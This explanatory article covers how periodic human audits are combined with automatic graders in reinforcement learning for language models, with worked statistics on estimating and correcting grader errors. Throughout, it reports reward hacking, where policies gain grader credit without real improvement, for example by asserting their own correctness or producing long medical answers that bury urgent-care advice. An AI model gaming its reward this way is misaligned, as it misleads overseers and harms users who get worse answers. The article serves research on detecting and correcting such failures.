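# Offline human checks combined with learned reward models in reinforcement learning for language models

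## How a learned reward trains a language model and where human checks enter

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions, writes code or gives advice. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Where a program can check the output, as with arithmetic or code, the program supplies the score. A program can't check most advice and explanations, so a second model, the automatic grader, scores them as a substitute for human judgement. The grader makes mistakes, and training makes the responses it overrates more likely. People can find some of these mistakes by reviewing a sample of the graded responses, on a slower schedule than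 the training.

### One training step

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to give medical advice, using about 20,000 medical prompts. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them. An algorithm then changed the policy's parameters to favour the better-scoring responses, and the updated policy wrote new responses for the next round. Responses written by the current version of the policy are called on-policy data.

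*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, describes the parameter change as the product of the direction that makes a given response more likely and a number for how good the response was. The policy learns about quality only through this number. A positive number makes the response more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

### Reward models and LLM judges

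One kind of grader is a reward model. Engineers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns a prompt and response into a single score. They fit it to preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons in which only the gap between the two scores counts:

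P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for a pair is −log of that probability, and fitting means lowering the average loss over all pairs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes a real preference pair. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Suppose a partly trained reward model scores that answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap between the scores is 1, which gives the user's choice a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would correct the gap nearly three times as strongly.

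Liu and colleagues point out that preference pairs identify only relative rewards. Adding ten to both scores in a pair, for example, leaves the comparison unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two dangerous answers in the right order without its scores showing that both are dangerous.

Developers can use an LLM judge without such fitting by prompting a general-purpose language model to grade responses, often against a checklist written for each prompt, called a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model draft 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. They weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding known pitfalls at 0.9. In one version of their method, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. In another version, the judge reads the whole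 checklist and returns one rating, which worked somewhat better.

Human judgement can shape a rubric before training starts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, notes that HealthBench, a test set of medical conversations, drew on 262 physicians. It also cites a benchmark on which judges were about 27% more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-written ones.

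A rubric can give a higher score to an answer that omits essential advice. Consider an invented rubric for the prompt "My baby has a fever," which comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical models trained on rubric scores. The rubric has one essential criterion (the answer explains when a fever needs urgent care), two important criteria and two optional ones, for a total weight of 3.0. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one earns 2.0 out of 3.0, or 0.67, while an answer that meets only the essential one earns 0.33.

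### From scores to an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in both of these medical studies, does not use raw scores. It compares each response with the others to the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four answers to the fever prompt. One meets all five criteria and scores 1.00, two lack only the urgent-care advice and score 0.67, and one contains only that advice and scores 0.33. The mean is 0.67, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update correctly makes the complete answer more likely, but it neither encourages nor discourages the two answers that omit the urgent-care advice, which is the most important part, and it makes the short, safe answer less likely.

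If the grader overrates all the answers to a prompt by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the error. The harmful errors are those that favour some answers over others, so a human check has to look for them. When all the answers in a group get the same score, the grader provides no information about which is better. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) at which all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in such groups, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

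Many pipelines also restrain the policy with a KL penalty. A frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of each response the policy writes, and the training code multiplies the difference between the two models' log-probabilities by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The average difference over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, measured in nats. If the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the frozen copy to write some answer, the difference is 2 nats, and a penalty weight of 0.05 reduces the reward by 0.1.

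The penalty limits both good and bad changes to the policy. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty weight of 0.04 restored the quality lost in training, but only because the policy ended up close to the untrained model and had learned little.

### Why people cannot grade everything, and why graders go bad

That study was small, with 64 prompts per update, 8 responses per prompt and 300 updates, but it still used 153,600 responses. A physician spending two minutes on each would need about 5,100 hours to grade them, and every update would have to wait for the grades. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) cites a 2026 training run for a model called Beam that produced over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, or roughly 40 a second. Lambert also estimates that human labels cost at least a hundred times as much as automatic ones.

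The automatic grader does nearly all the grading, and the policy adapts to it. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its automatic score without the improvement that the score should measure. *OPD Before RL* describes a simple case in which responses included claims that they were correct, and the judge could give them high scores for it. The fix was a new judge prompt that denied credit for such claims alone and required the judge to quote supporting text. Reward models have the same weakness. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it saw reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model used to train that system, and warns that such hacking can worsen performance on complex reasoning.

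*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Reward hacking is then a rise in bias while true quality stays flat or falls. This also helps explain how a grader can pass a careful test before training and fail later. Developers run the test on responses from the starting policy. Training then shifts the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of response that the grader overrates and that were rare in the test.

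Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical rubric criteria. The researchers then trained a policy on GPT-4o-mini's scores and, every 25 updates, checked the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end, although the judge stayed the same and only the policy's answers changed. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Each configuration had a single training run, and the panel consisted of models rather than physicians, so it may share blind spots with the judges.

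### What "offline" means

The word "offline" has more than one use in this field. In the classic pipeline, which InstructGPT made standard in 2022, people compare responses, engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model against that fixed reward model. The human comparisons are offline in the sense that people finish making them before reinforcement learning begins.

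Offline reinforcement learning differs from offline human checking because "offline" refers to the responses rather than the people. The policy learns from a fixed dataset and generates no new responses during training. Direct Preference Optimization commonly works this way, adjusting the policy on stored preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Training continues during an offline human check, with the policy writing responses and the automatic grader scoring them. From time to time, someone draws an audit sample, at random or by a rule such as "the longest answers", and sends it to people to judge. By the time their verdicts come back, the policy has been updated, so the verdicts are stale labels that describe an earlier version's responses. How much the staleness matters depends on what the team wants the labels for.

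### Four uses of a periodic review

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a failure that a review would need to catch. Training raised the medical model's score on the kind of rubric it trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, on physician-written criteria that training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model's answer to the parent with the feverish baby ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which concerns burying the referral in verbose text. A language model did this scoring too, so the figures only suggest what physicians might have found.

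Comparing the judge's grades with physicians' reviews gives an estimate of its error rates. Suppose physicians review 400 of the model's answers, accepting 240 and rejecting 160 (the numbers are invented). The judge had passed 216 of the acceptable answers and 64 of the unacceptable ones. Its false negative rate, the share of good answers it fails, is 24/240, or 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of bad answers it passes, is 64/160, or 40%. Overall agreement is 78%, which doesn't show that the judge errs much more often on bad answers than on good ones.

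The result depends on what the physicians are asked to judge. In a run with a strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while graders without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Physicians who only check the judge's decision on each rubric item could find almost no errors and still miss bad answers, so they also need to judge each response as a whole.

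**Recalibrating the scores.** A grader is well calibrated if about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are acceptable. In the invented sample, physicians accepted 216 of the 280 answers that the judge passed and 24 of the 120 that it failed, so the recalibrated scores are about 0.77 for a pass and 0.20 for a fail. These values give a better estimate of the model's quality. But if they are the only reward in GRPO, replacing 1 and 0 with 0.77 and 0.20 leaves the advantages unchanged, because the algorithm subtracts the mean and divides by the spread. To affect training, the correction has to treat some passes differently from others. If physicians accept 133 of 140 short passed answers but only 83 of 140 long ones, a pass scores 0.95 for a short answer and 0.59 for a long one, and the policy then gets less reward for long answers that pass.

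**Correcting labels and refitting the grader.** Engineers can use the physicians' verdicts to correct the grader. They can refit a reward model with the corrected preference pairs added, or fine-tune an LLM judge or rewrite its prompt or rubric. A physician reading the fever answer would probably notice that no criterion penalised burying the referral. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a repair of this type, though no human review had prompted it. The new rubric gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them and had no faults such as delaying urgent care. A policy trained on it scored 36.8 for appropriateness, against 26.0 under the old rubric and 54.1 for the untrained model. The repair helped, but appropriateness was still well below where it started. A refitted grader also has new errors that the policy can exploit, so the team has to check again.

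The grader's own score is a poor guide to when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score peaked at or near the final checkpoint. Under the weak judge, however, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge to regrade the policy's answers every 20 updates and checks whether the two judges' scores diverge. A constant bias in either judge shifts its scores up or down but cannot make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. Physicians could do this regrading less often, if they apply the same standard each time.

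The intervals between human checks may have to be short. In a repeat of the fever model's training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 updates and ended at 23.8. Physicians who reviewed answers from update 50 would have seen more than half of the eventual drop. If their verdicts had arrived at update 150, the team would have wasted 100 updates of computing, but it could still have gone back to an earlier checkpoint. The labels would still be accurate for that purpose, because they describe the checkpoint that wrote the answers.

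## Theory: estimating a grader's errors from a sample of human labels

A team deciding whether to keep a checkpoint needs to know how good the checkpoint's responses are, but it has human labels for only a few of them. Suppose the policy generates 10,000 responses, the automatic grader scores them all, and people review 200. Several statistical methods can combine the 200 human labels with the 10,000 less reliable grader scores. These methods make different assumptions about the grader, some of which fail when the policy changes.

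### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

The oldest method needs only the grader's two error rates. A grader passes most of the good responses and some of the bad ones, so its pass rate is a mixture:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

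If a grader passes 10% of bad responses, fails 20% of good ones and passes 45% of all responses, the true share of good responses is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The raw pass rate of this grader is higher than the true share of good responses when that share is below a third, and lower when it is above a third. The raw pass rate also changes less than the true share does, rising by only seven percentage points when the true share rises by ten.

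In practice nobody knows the two error rates exactly. People estimate them from an audit sample, and the uncertainty carries over into the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / (1 − FPR − FNR)²

where p is the observed rate over n responses, θ is the corrected rate, FPR and FNR are the two error rates, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the audit sample. With 10,000 automatic scores and an audit of 100 bad and 100 good responses, the standard error in the example is 3.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so grading another 100,000 responses automatically would hardly narrow it. The denominator matters too. As the two error rates approach a total of 100%, the grader becomes no better than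 chance and the correction divides by almost nothing.

A team could also ignore the grader and report the share of the 200 responses that people accepted. That estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, slightly smaller than that of the corrected estimate. If the true rate is 50% and the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier benchmark for the judge.

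In simulations with 200 human labels and 1,000 judged responses, the interval around the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw rate almost never did. A single pair of error rates can still hide large differences between kinds of response, such as short and long ones, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a stratified version of its estimator, which allows the judge's reliability to vary across the outputs.

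### Prediction-powered inference

The second method starts from the grader's average score and uses the audit to estimate how far off that average is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For a pass rate, the estimate is

mean automatic score on everything + mean of (human label − automatic score) on the audit sample

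Suppose the grader passes 58% of the 10,000 responses. In a random audit of 200, it passes 112 (56%) and people accept 96 (48%). The human rate is 8 points lower than the grader's, so the estimated human acceptance rate for all 10,000 is 58% − 8 points = 50%.

The derivation takes one step. In a random audit, the expected difference between human and automatic scores is the same as in the full set. Adding it to the automatic average cancels the grader's bias, whatever its size or direction. The standard error is approximately

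√[variance of (human − automatic)/n + variance of automatic scores/N]

with n human labels and N automatic scores. If the grader usually agrees with people, the differences are mostly zero and vary little, which makes the first term small. (Strictly, Angelopoulos and colleagues take the automatic average over responses outside the audit sample, but with 10,000 responses this hardly matters.)

A poor grader can make this estimate worse than the human labels alone. With pass rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.3 between grader and human, the standard error is 4.2 points, against 3.5 without the grader. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a tuning weight λ:

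human mean on the audit sample + λ × (automatic mean on everything − automatic mean on the audit sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. This form also makes it easier to see why an imperfect grader helps. In the example, the grader passes 56% of the audited responses but 58% of the whole set, which suggests that the audited responses were slightly worse than average. The human rate should therefore be adjusted upward. The best weight, about 0.8, raises it from 48% to 49.6%.

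The best weight and the gain from using it both depend on the correlation r between human and automatic scores. When the automatic scores far outnumber the human labels, tuning the weight reduces the variance to about 1 − r² of the variance from human labels alone. For 200 labels and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error without the grader is √(0.25/200), or 0.035. A correlation of 0.8, which here means about 90% agreement, reduces it to 0.022. The team would have needed about 540 human labels to get the same precision without the grader. Unlimited automatic scores would raise that number only to about 556.

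A more ordinary grader helps less. In the invented audit of 400 medical answers described earlier, the judge agreed with physicians on 78%. The correlation between their grades is 0.53, so the 400 labels combined with the judge's grades would be about as informative as 560 labels alone.

Comparing two checkpoints is harder than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. If each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, the standard error of their difference is 3.1 points. A five-point decline could then be chance, though a 20-point decline would be obvious.

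### Old labels and a changed policy

Both methods can go wrong when the audit describes an earlier policy, but in different circumstances. In an audit where half of the responses were good, the grader with error rates of 10% and 20% passed 45% of all responses, five points too few. If the policy then improves until 80% of its responses are good, and the grader's error rates stay the same, the grader passes 66%. Adding the old five-point difference gives only 71%, while the error-rate correction gives exactly 80%. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased when the share of good responses differed between the audit and the responses under evaluation.

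Now suppose the policy doesn't improve but learns to write bad responses that the grader passes. Half of its responses are still good, but the grader's false positive rate has risen from 10% to 30%, and it passes 55% of all responses. With the old audit, the error-rate correction estimates that 64% of responses are good, and prediction-powered inference estimates 60%. Either way, the team sees progress that did not happen. This is the more worrying case in reinforcement learning, and the panel results of Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it happens in practice. Only labels on the current policy's responses can correct the estimate.

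The labels used to measure a grader's errors also must not have been used to train it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the guarantee depends on predictions made independently of the data used for inference. If engineers refit a reward model on 200 human labels and then use the same labels to measure its bias, they will probably underestimate the bias. A team that wants to both repair the grader and measure its bias needs to set some labels aside for measurement, or split the labels in two, refit on one half and measure on the other, then swap the halves.

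### A limit on how many labels a grader can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how much any such method can gain. If scores are pass/fail, the audit sample is random and the estimator is right on average, its variance can't be lower than that of optimally tuned prediction-powered inference. The human labels can therefore be worth at most 1/(1 − r²) times their number.

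Their main result concerns a judge that agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades gives a good response. Under that condition, r² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels, which means reducing the number needed by half. Intuitively, the judge's own errors are at least as common as the failures it is supposed to find.

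The example in which 200 labels were worth 540 is consistent with the limit, because that grader agreed with people about 90% of the time while the policy succeeded only half the time. Training tends to remove this advantage. With fixed error rates of 10% and 20%, 200 human labels are worth up to 396 when half of the responses are good, but at most 258 when 90% are good. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are fewer bad responses to find, and its mistakes on good responses outnumber them.

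Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbot responses. With pass/fail scores, the gain was below a factor of two, often far below, except when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of hard verdicts helped somewhat.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. A judge with a good reference answer might be that accurate, though a team would have to measure it. The theorem also covers only the average score, not how many labels people need to find a particular fault or train a better reward model.

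High agreement does not guarantee any gain. Suppose 95% of responses are good and a judge passes a random 95% of all responses. It agrees with people about 90% of the time and has no average bias, but its verdicts have zero correlation with theirs. A judge with high agreement can also misrank checkpoints. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can overestimate one model's pass rate by up to 15 points and underestimate another's by as much. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two checkpoints whose true pass rates are almost 30 points apart.

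### Random and targeted audits

The estimates so far assume that the audit sample is random, but reviewers who want to find errors would rather look where they expect them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 responses are long, and the grader is wrong on 20% of these and 2% of the 9,000 short ones. It makes 380 errors, a rate of 3.8%. A random audit of 200 responses would find about eight errors, while an audit of 150 long and 50 short responses would find about 31.

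The error rate in the targeted audit is 15.5%, four times the true rate. To correct this, the team weights each label by one over its chance of selection. A long response had a 15% chance, so each one sampled stands for 6.7 long responses. A short response had a 0.56% chance, so each one sampled stands for 180 short responses. The 30 errors among the sampled long responses then represent 200 errors and the single error among the short ones represents 180, for the correct total of 380.

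But that one short response accounts for nearly half of the estimate. If the reviewers had found two errors among the short responses, the estimated rate would have been 5.6%, and if they had found none, it would have been 2%. The standard error is 1.8 points, against 1.4 for the random audit, so the targeted audit finds more errors but measures their rate less precisely. A milder preference for long responses works reasonably well for both purposes. With 48 long and 152 short responses, reviewers would find about 13 errors, and the standard error would fall to 1.2 points.

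Weighting cannot correct for responses that had no chance of being selected. If people review only the 200 longest answers, they will never see a fault that occurs only in short ones. A team that targets its audits can guard against this by keeping part of the budget for random checks.

Researchers have also studied how to choose the sample and how large to make it. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* uses the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure of consistency between raters, to derive a bound on the number of human annotations needed to evaluate a judge. Stratifying the sample, or dividing the responses into groups, does not remove the limit on how many human labels a judge can save, because the bound based on correlation still applies within each group. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, adding a judge to a stratified sample of strong models' responses rarely more than doubled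 the value of the labels.

### Dividing a budget between labels and preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade a single answer. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide a fixed budget between these two kinds of judgement. Two AI models each guess the correct label for every item, at no cost. A person can then say which guess is closer to the truth for one unit of money, or supply the true label for a higher price. The true label also shows which guess was closer.

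Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, starts with a small set of items that already have true labels. It uses them to estimate how much a true label or a preference would reduce the uncertainty of the final estimate, given an item's features and the two guesses. It then sets each item's probabilities of receiving a true label, a preference or neither to minimise the estimate's variance within the budget, and draws at random from these options. The final estimate weights each true label by one over its probability of selection, as in the targeted audit above, and a minimum probability keeps the weights finite.

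Dong and colleagues prove that preferences cannot fully replace true labels when the true labels carry information that the preferences lack. As the share of true labels approaches zero, the variance grows without limit. For example, if two guesses are both too high, a person can say which is closer, but no number of such comparisons is enough to find the true value.

In the simpler version of the method, which ignores differences between items, preferences are worth buying if they provide more information per dollar than true labels. For example, if a preference provides a fifth as much information as a true label, some preferences are worth buying once a true label costs more than five times as much as a preference.

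The researchers tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. They used guesses from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 to estimate how hedging words such as "maybe" relate to politeness. When a true label cost as much as 100 preferences, the method gave narrower intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and the intervals still contained the reference value about 90% of the time, as intended. However, the researchers computed the preferences from the human ratings instead of asking annotators for them, so the preferences were always consistent with the true labels. Real annotators would make mistakes, which would make the preferences less useful. The test also estimated a statistical relationship, so a team would still have to show that the same division of money works for auditing a reward.

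### What an audit can miss

A grader may make errors even if an audit finds none. If the grader is wrong on a share e of its judgements, the chance of seeing no errors in n random checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. For 50 checks, this chance is 5% when e is 5.8%, so an audit of 50 that finds no errors is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. When no errors are found, the 95% upper confidence limit on e is approximately 3/n.

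The same formula gives the number of checks needed to see a fault at least once:

| Share of outputs with the fault | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 50 checks | Chance of seeing it in 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% | 39% |

These figures assume that reviewers always recognise the fault. If they notice it only 70% of the time, finding a fault that affects 1% of outputs takes about 430 checks. In a run of 153,600 responses, the size of the small medical run described earlier, the grader would score about 150 responses containing a fault that affects 0.1% of outputs. If training makes the fault more common, later audits are much more likely to catch it. Once it affects a tenth of the responses, 29 checks are usually enough.

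Recent papers often support their automatic graders with a small human check. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compare cheap judges as sources of reward, using three expensive models as the reference. Two experts reviewed 50 medical rubric criteria graded by one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, and found no errors. Plesner and colleagues note that this does not establish perfect accuracy. By the calculation above, the error rate could still be nearly 6%, even with two reviewers, because the sample is still only 50 criteria. The limit could be higher still, because tasks in this benchmark have about 12 criteria on average, so the 50 might come from only a handful of responses.

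For reward hacking, the false positive rate matters most, and only criteria that a response fails to meet provide evidence about it. If, for example, 15 of the 50 criteria were unmet and the check found no grader errors, the false positive rate could still be as high as 18%.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 984 cases for reward models that score the individual steps of a tool-using agent. Each case pairs a correct action with a wrong one, and three language models voted on whether the pairing was right. In a random sample of 100 verified results, people agreed with the language models on 96%. Four disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 1% to 10%, or roughly 10 to 100 doubtful labels across the 984 cases. The check is good evidence that most of the labels are sound, but a gap of two or three points between reward models on this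 test could come from errors in the labels.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, checked the judges they used to detect reward hacking and to decide whether a model's text described it. Two annotators gave 120 labels each, and the judges matched 211 of the 240 (88%). Treating these as 240 independent comparisons gives a 95% interval of about 84% to 92%. The paper also reports how often the annotators agreed, so they must have labelled many of the same items, which makes the real interval wider. With only 120 distinct items, it would be roughly 82% to 94%.

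The annotators agreed with each other on 93% of items. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong about 4% of the time, and the judges were wrong on about 9% of items rather than the 12% found in the raw comparison. If the annotators and the judges tended to make the same mistakes, the judges' true error rate could be higher, and more labels from the same annotators would not reveal it.

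## Theory: carrying a human correction into the training update

GRPO only compares the answers to a prompt with one another, so subtracting the grader's average error from every score does not change the training update. A team can therefore measure that error exactly, correct for it and still train the policy in the wrong direction. Human labels affect training only if they raise or lower the scores of some answers relative to other answers to the same prompt.

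### The correction as a gradient

The policy gradient is the direction in which an update moves the policy's parameters. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Let a be the automatic score of a response y, h the human verdict and π(y) the probability of the response. Since h = a + (h − a), the gradient that human verdicts would produce has two parts:

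E[h ∇log π(y)] = E[a ∇log π(y)] + E[(h − a) ∇log π(y)]

The grader supplies the first part for every response, and people supply the second for an audit sample. This is the same construction as prediction-powered inference, except that each difference between the human and automatic scores now multiplies a direction.

If the difference is the same number c for all responses to a prompt, the second part is c × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals c × ∇Σ π(y). This gradient is zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so only errors that differ between responses can push the policy in the wrong direction.

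A hypothetical policy writes three kinds of answer to one prompt and has a separate parameter for each kind. The training update changes each parameter in proportion to the probability of that kind times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

| Kind of answer | Probability | Grader's score | Human verdict | Push from grader | Push from correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
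| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Long and bad | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Short and bad | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | +0.06 | −0.10 |

The grader's average is 0.8 and the human average is 0.5. Subtracting the 0.3 difference from all three scores leaves the "push from grader" column unchanged, so the long bad answers still become more likely. The human correction makes them less likely. It also strengthens the push towards good answers, even though the grader had scored those correctly, because their reward is further above the corrected average.

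In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out which errors matter in a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients and a policy that is linear in its features. An error on a response that scores below the policy's average usually does little harm, because training moves probability away from that response anyway. An error on a sufficiently improbable response also has almost no effect, but the probability threshold in their theorem shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless over 50 updates may not be over 500.

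Some grader errors help training. If the policy often writes a mediocre answer, training can concentrate on that answer and stall there for an arbitrarily long time. A grader that scores the answer too low helps the policy move on from it. Shang and colleagues also built versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by how much it harms training. These typically predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. The theory suggests that audits prioritise labelling responses that the policy writes often and the grader scores above average.

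The practical difficulty with the correction term is noise. The small medical run described earlier used 512 responses per update for 300 updates. If people labelled 600 responses over the whole run, each update would have only two labels for estimating a direction in a space of billions of parameters.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that adding more automatic labels can't solve this. Unless the automatic and human gradients are perfectly correlated, an unbiased correction has a variance of at least S/n, where n is the number of human labels in the update and S is the part of the human gradient's variance that the automatic gradient can't predict. Their remedy is to apply only part of the correction. If B is the size of the grader's bias in the gradient, the best fraction is

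B² / (B² + S/n)

and the expected squared error falls to that same fraction of S/n. When B² is a quarter of S/n, for example, the method applies a fifth of the correction, and the squared error is a fifth of what the full correction would give. When the grader is badly biased, the fraction approaches 1. The method estimates these quantities during training. Frankel and colleagues tested it on models of up to 3 billion parameters and report better results than earlier ways of mixing scarce human labels with automatic ones.

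The formula optimises each update separately, which may be the wrong target when the concern is reward hacking. Random noise partly averages out over hundreds of updates, but the remaining bias pushes the policy in the same direction each time. A team concerned about reward hacking would therefore probably want to apply more of the correction than the formula gives.

### What recalibration can change

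A team with few labels can use them to recalibrate the scores instead. The usual methods fit a monotone curve from score to acceptance rate, so a higher score never gets a lower rate.

This gives scores a common meaning across prompts, which raw reward-model scores lack because preference pairs identify only relative rewards. The team can then set one pass mark for all prompts, or combine the score with another reward in sensible proportions. But the acceptance rate is an average over prompts, so a single curve for all of them will not correct a reward model that scores responses to one particular prompt too high.

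Recalibration changes the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt, but not their order. Suppose three answers have raw scores of 1, 2 and 4, and people accept 50%, 80% and 90% of answers with those scores. Under GRPO, the raw scores give advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and +1.34, and the recalibrated scores give −1.37, +0.39 and +0.98. The update then encourages the middle answer instead of discouraging it, which is reasonable because people accept answers with its score almost as often as those with the top score.

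But if people would reject the third answer, no monotone curve can move it below the other two. When an audit shows that high-scoring answers are no more acceptable than middling ones, the best option is a flat curve that gives both the same reward. This stops rewarding the policy for following the grader's mistake, but gives it no incentive to undo what it has already learned from that mistake. Reversing the order requires information other than the score, such as the length of the answer in the earlier example.

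### Correcting for known error rates

For pass/fail graders, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the old error-rate correction to each response. They assume that the grader passes any bad response with probability FPR and fails any good one with probability FNR, and they replace the reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

If 10% of bad responses pass and 20% of good ones fail, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. It then averages 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones.

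Without the correction, good responses receive an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.1, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the gradient is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − FPR − FNR, in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The gradient's direction is still correct, but the KL penalty does not shrink with it, so the policy settles closer to its starting point and at a lower accuracy.

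Subtracting the group mean also cancels the "− FPR" in the formula. If all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO therefore just divides every advantage by 0.7. Multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by 0.7 would give the same balance between reward and penalty, so a team might get some of the benefit by retuning that weight, without any human labels.

In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore estimate what the standard deviation would be without the grader's errors and divide by that instead. This adjustment matters most on easy prompts. Without it, the same error rates shrink the gradient to about 70% of its correct size when the policy succeeds half the time, and to 47% when it succeeds 90% of the time.

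They first simulated the errors by flipping correct rewards at random, then used two existing reward models whose error rates they had estimated. These are the results for Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Policy | Grader | FPR / FNR | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Simulated | 0.10 / 0.20 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Simulated | 0.40 / 0.50 | 48.4% | 56.3% |
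| Llama-3.2-1B | Simulated | 0.10 / 0.20 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Simulated | 0.40 / 0.50 | 35.0% | 38.5% |
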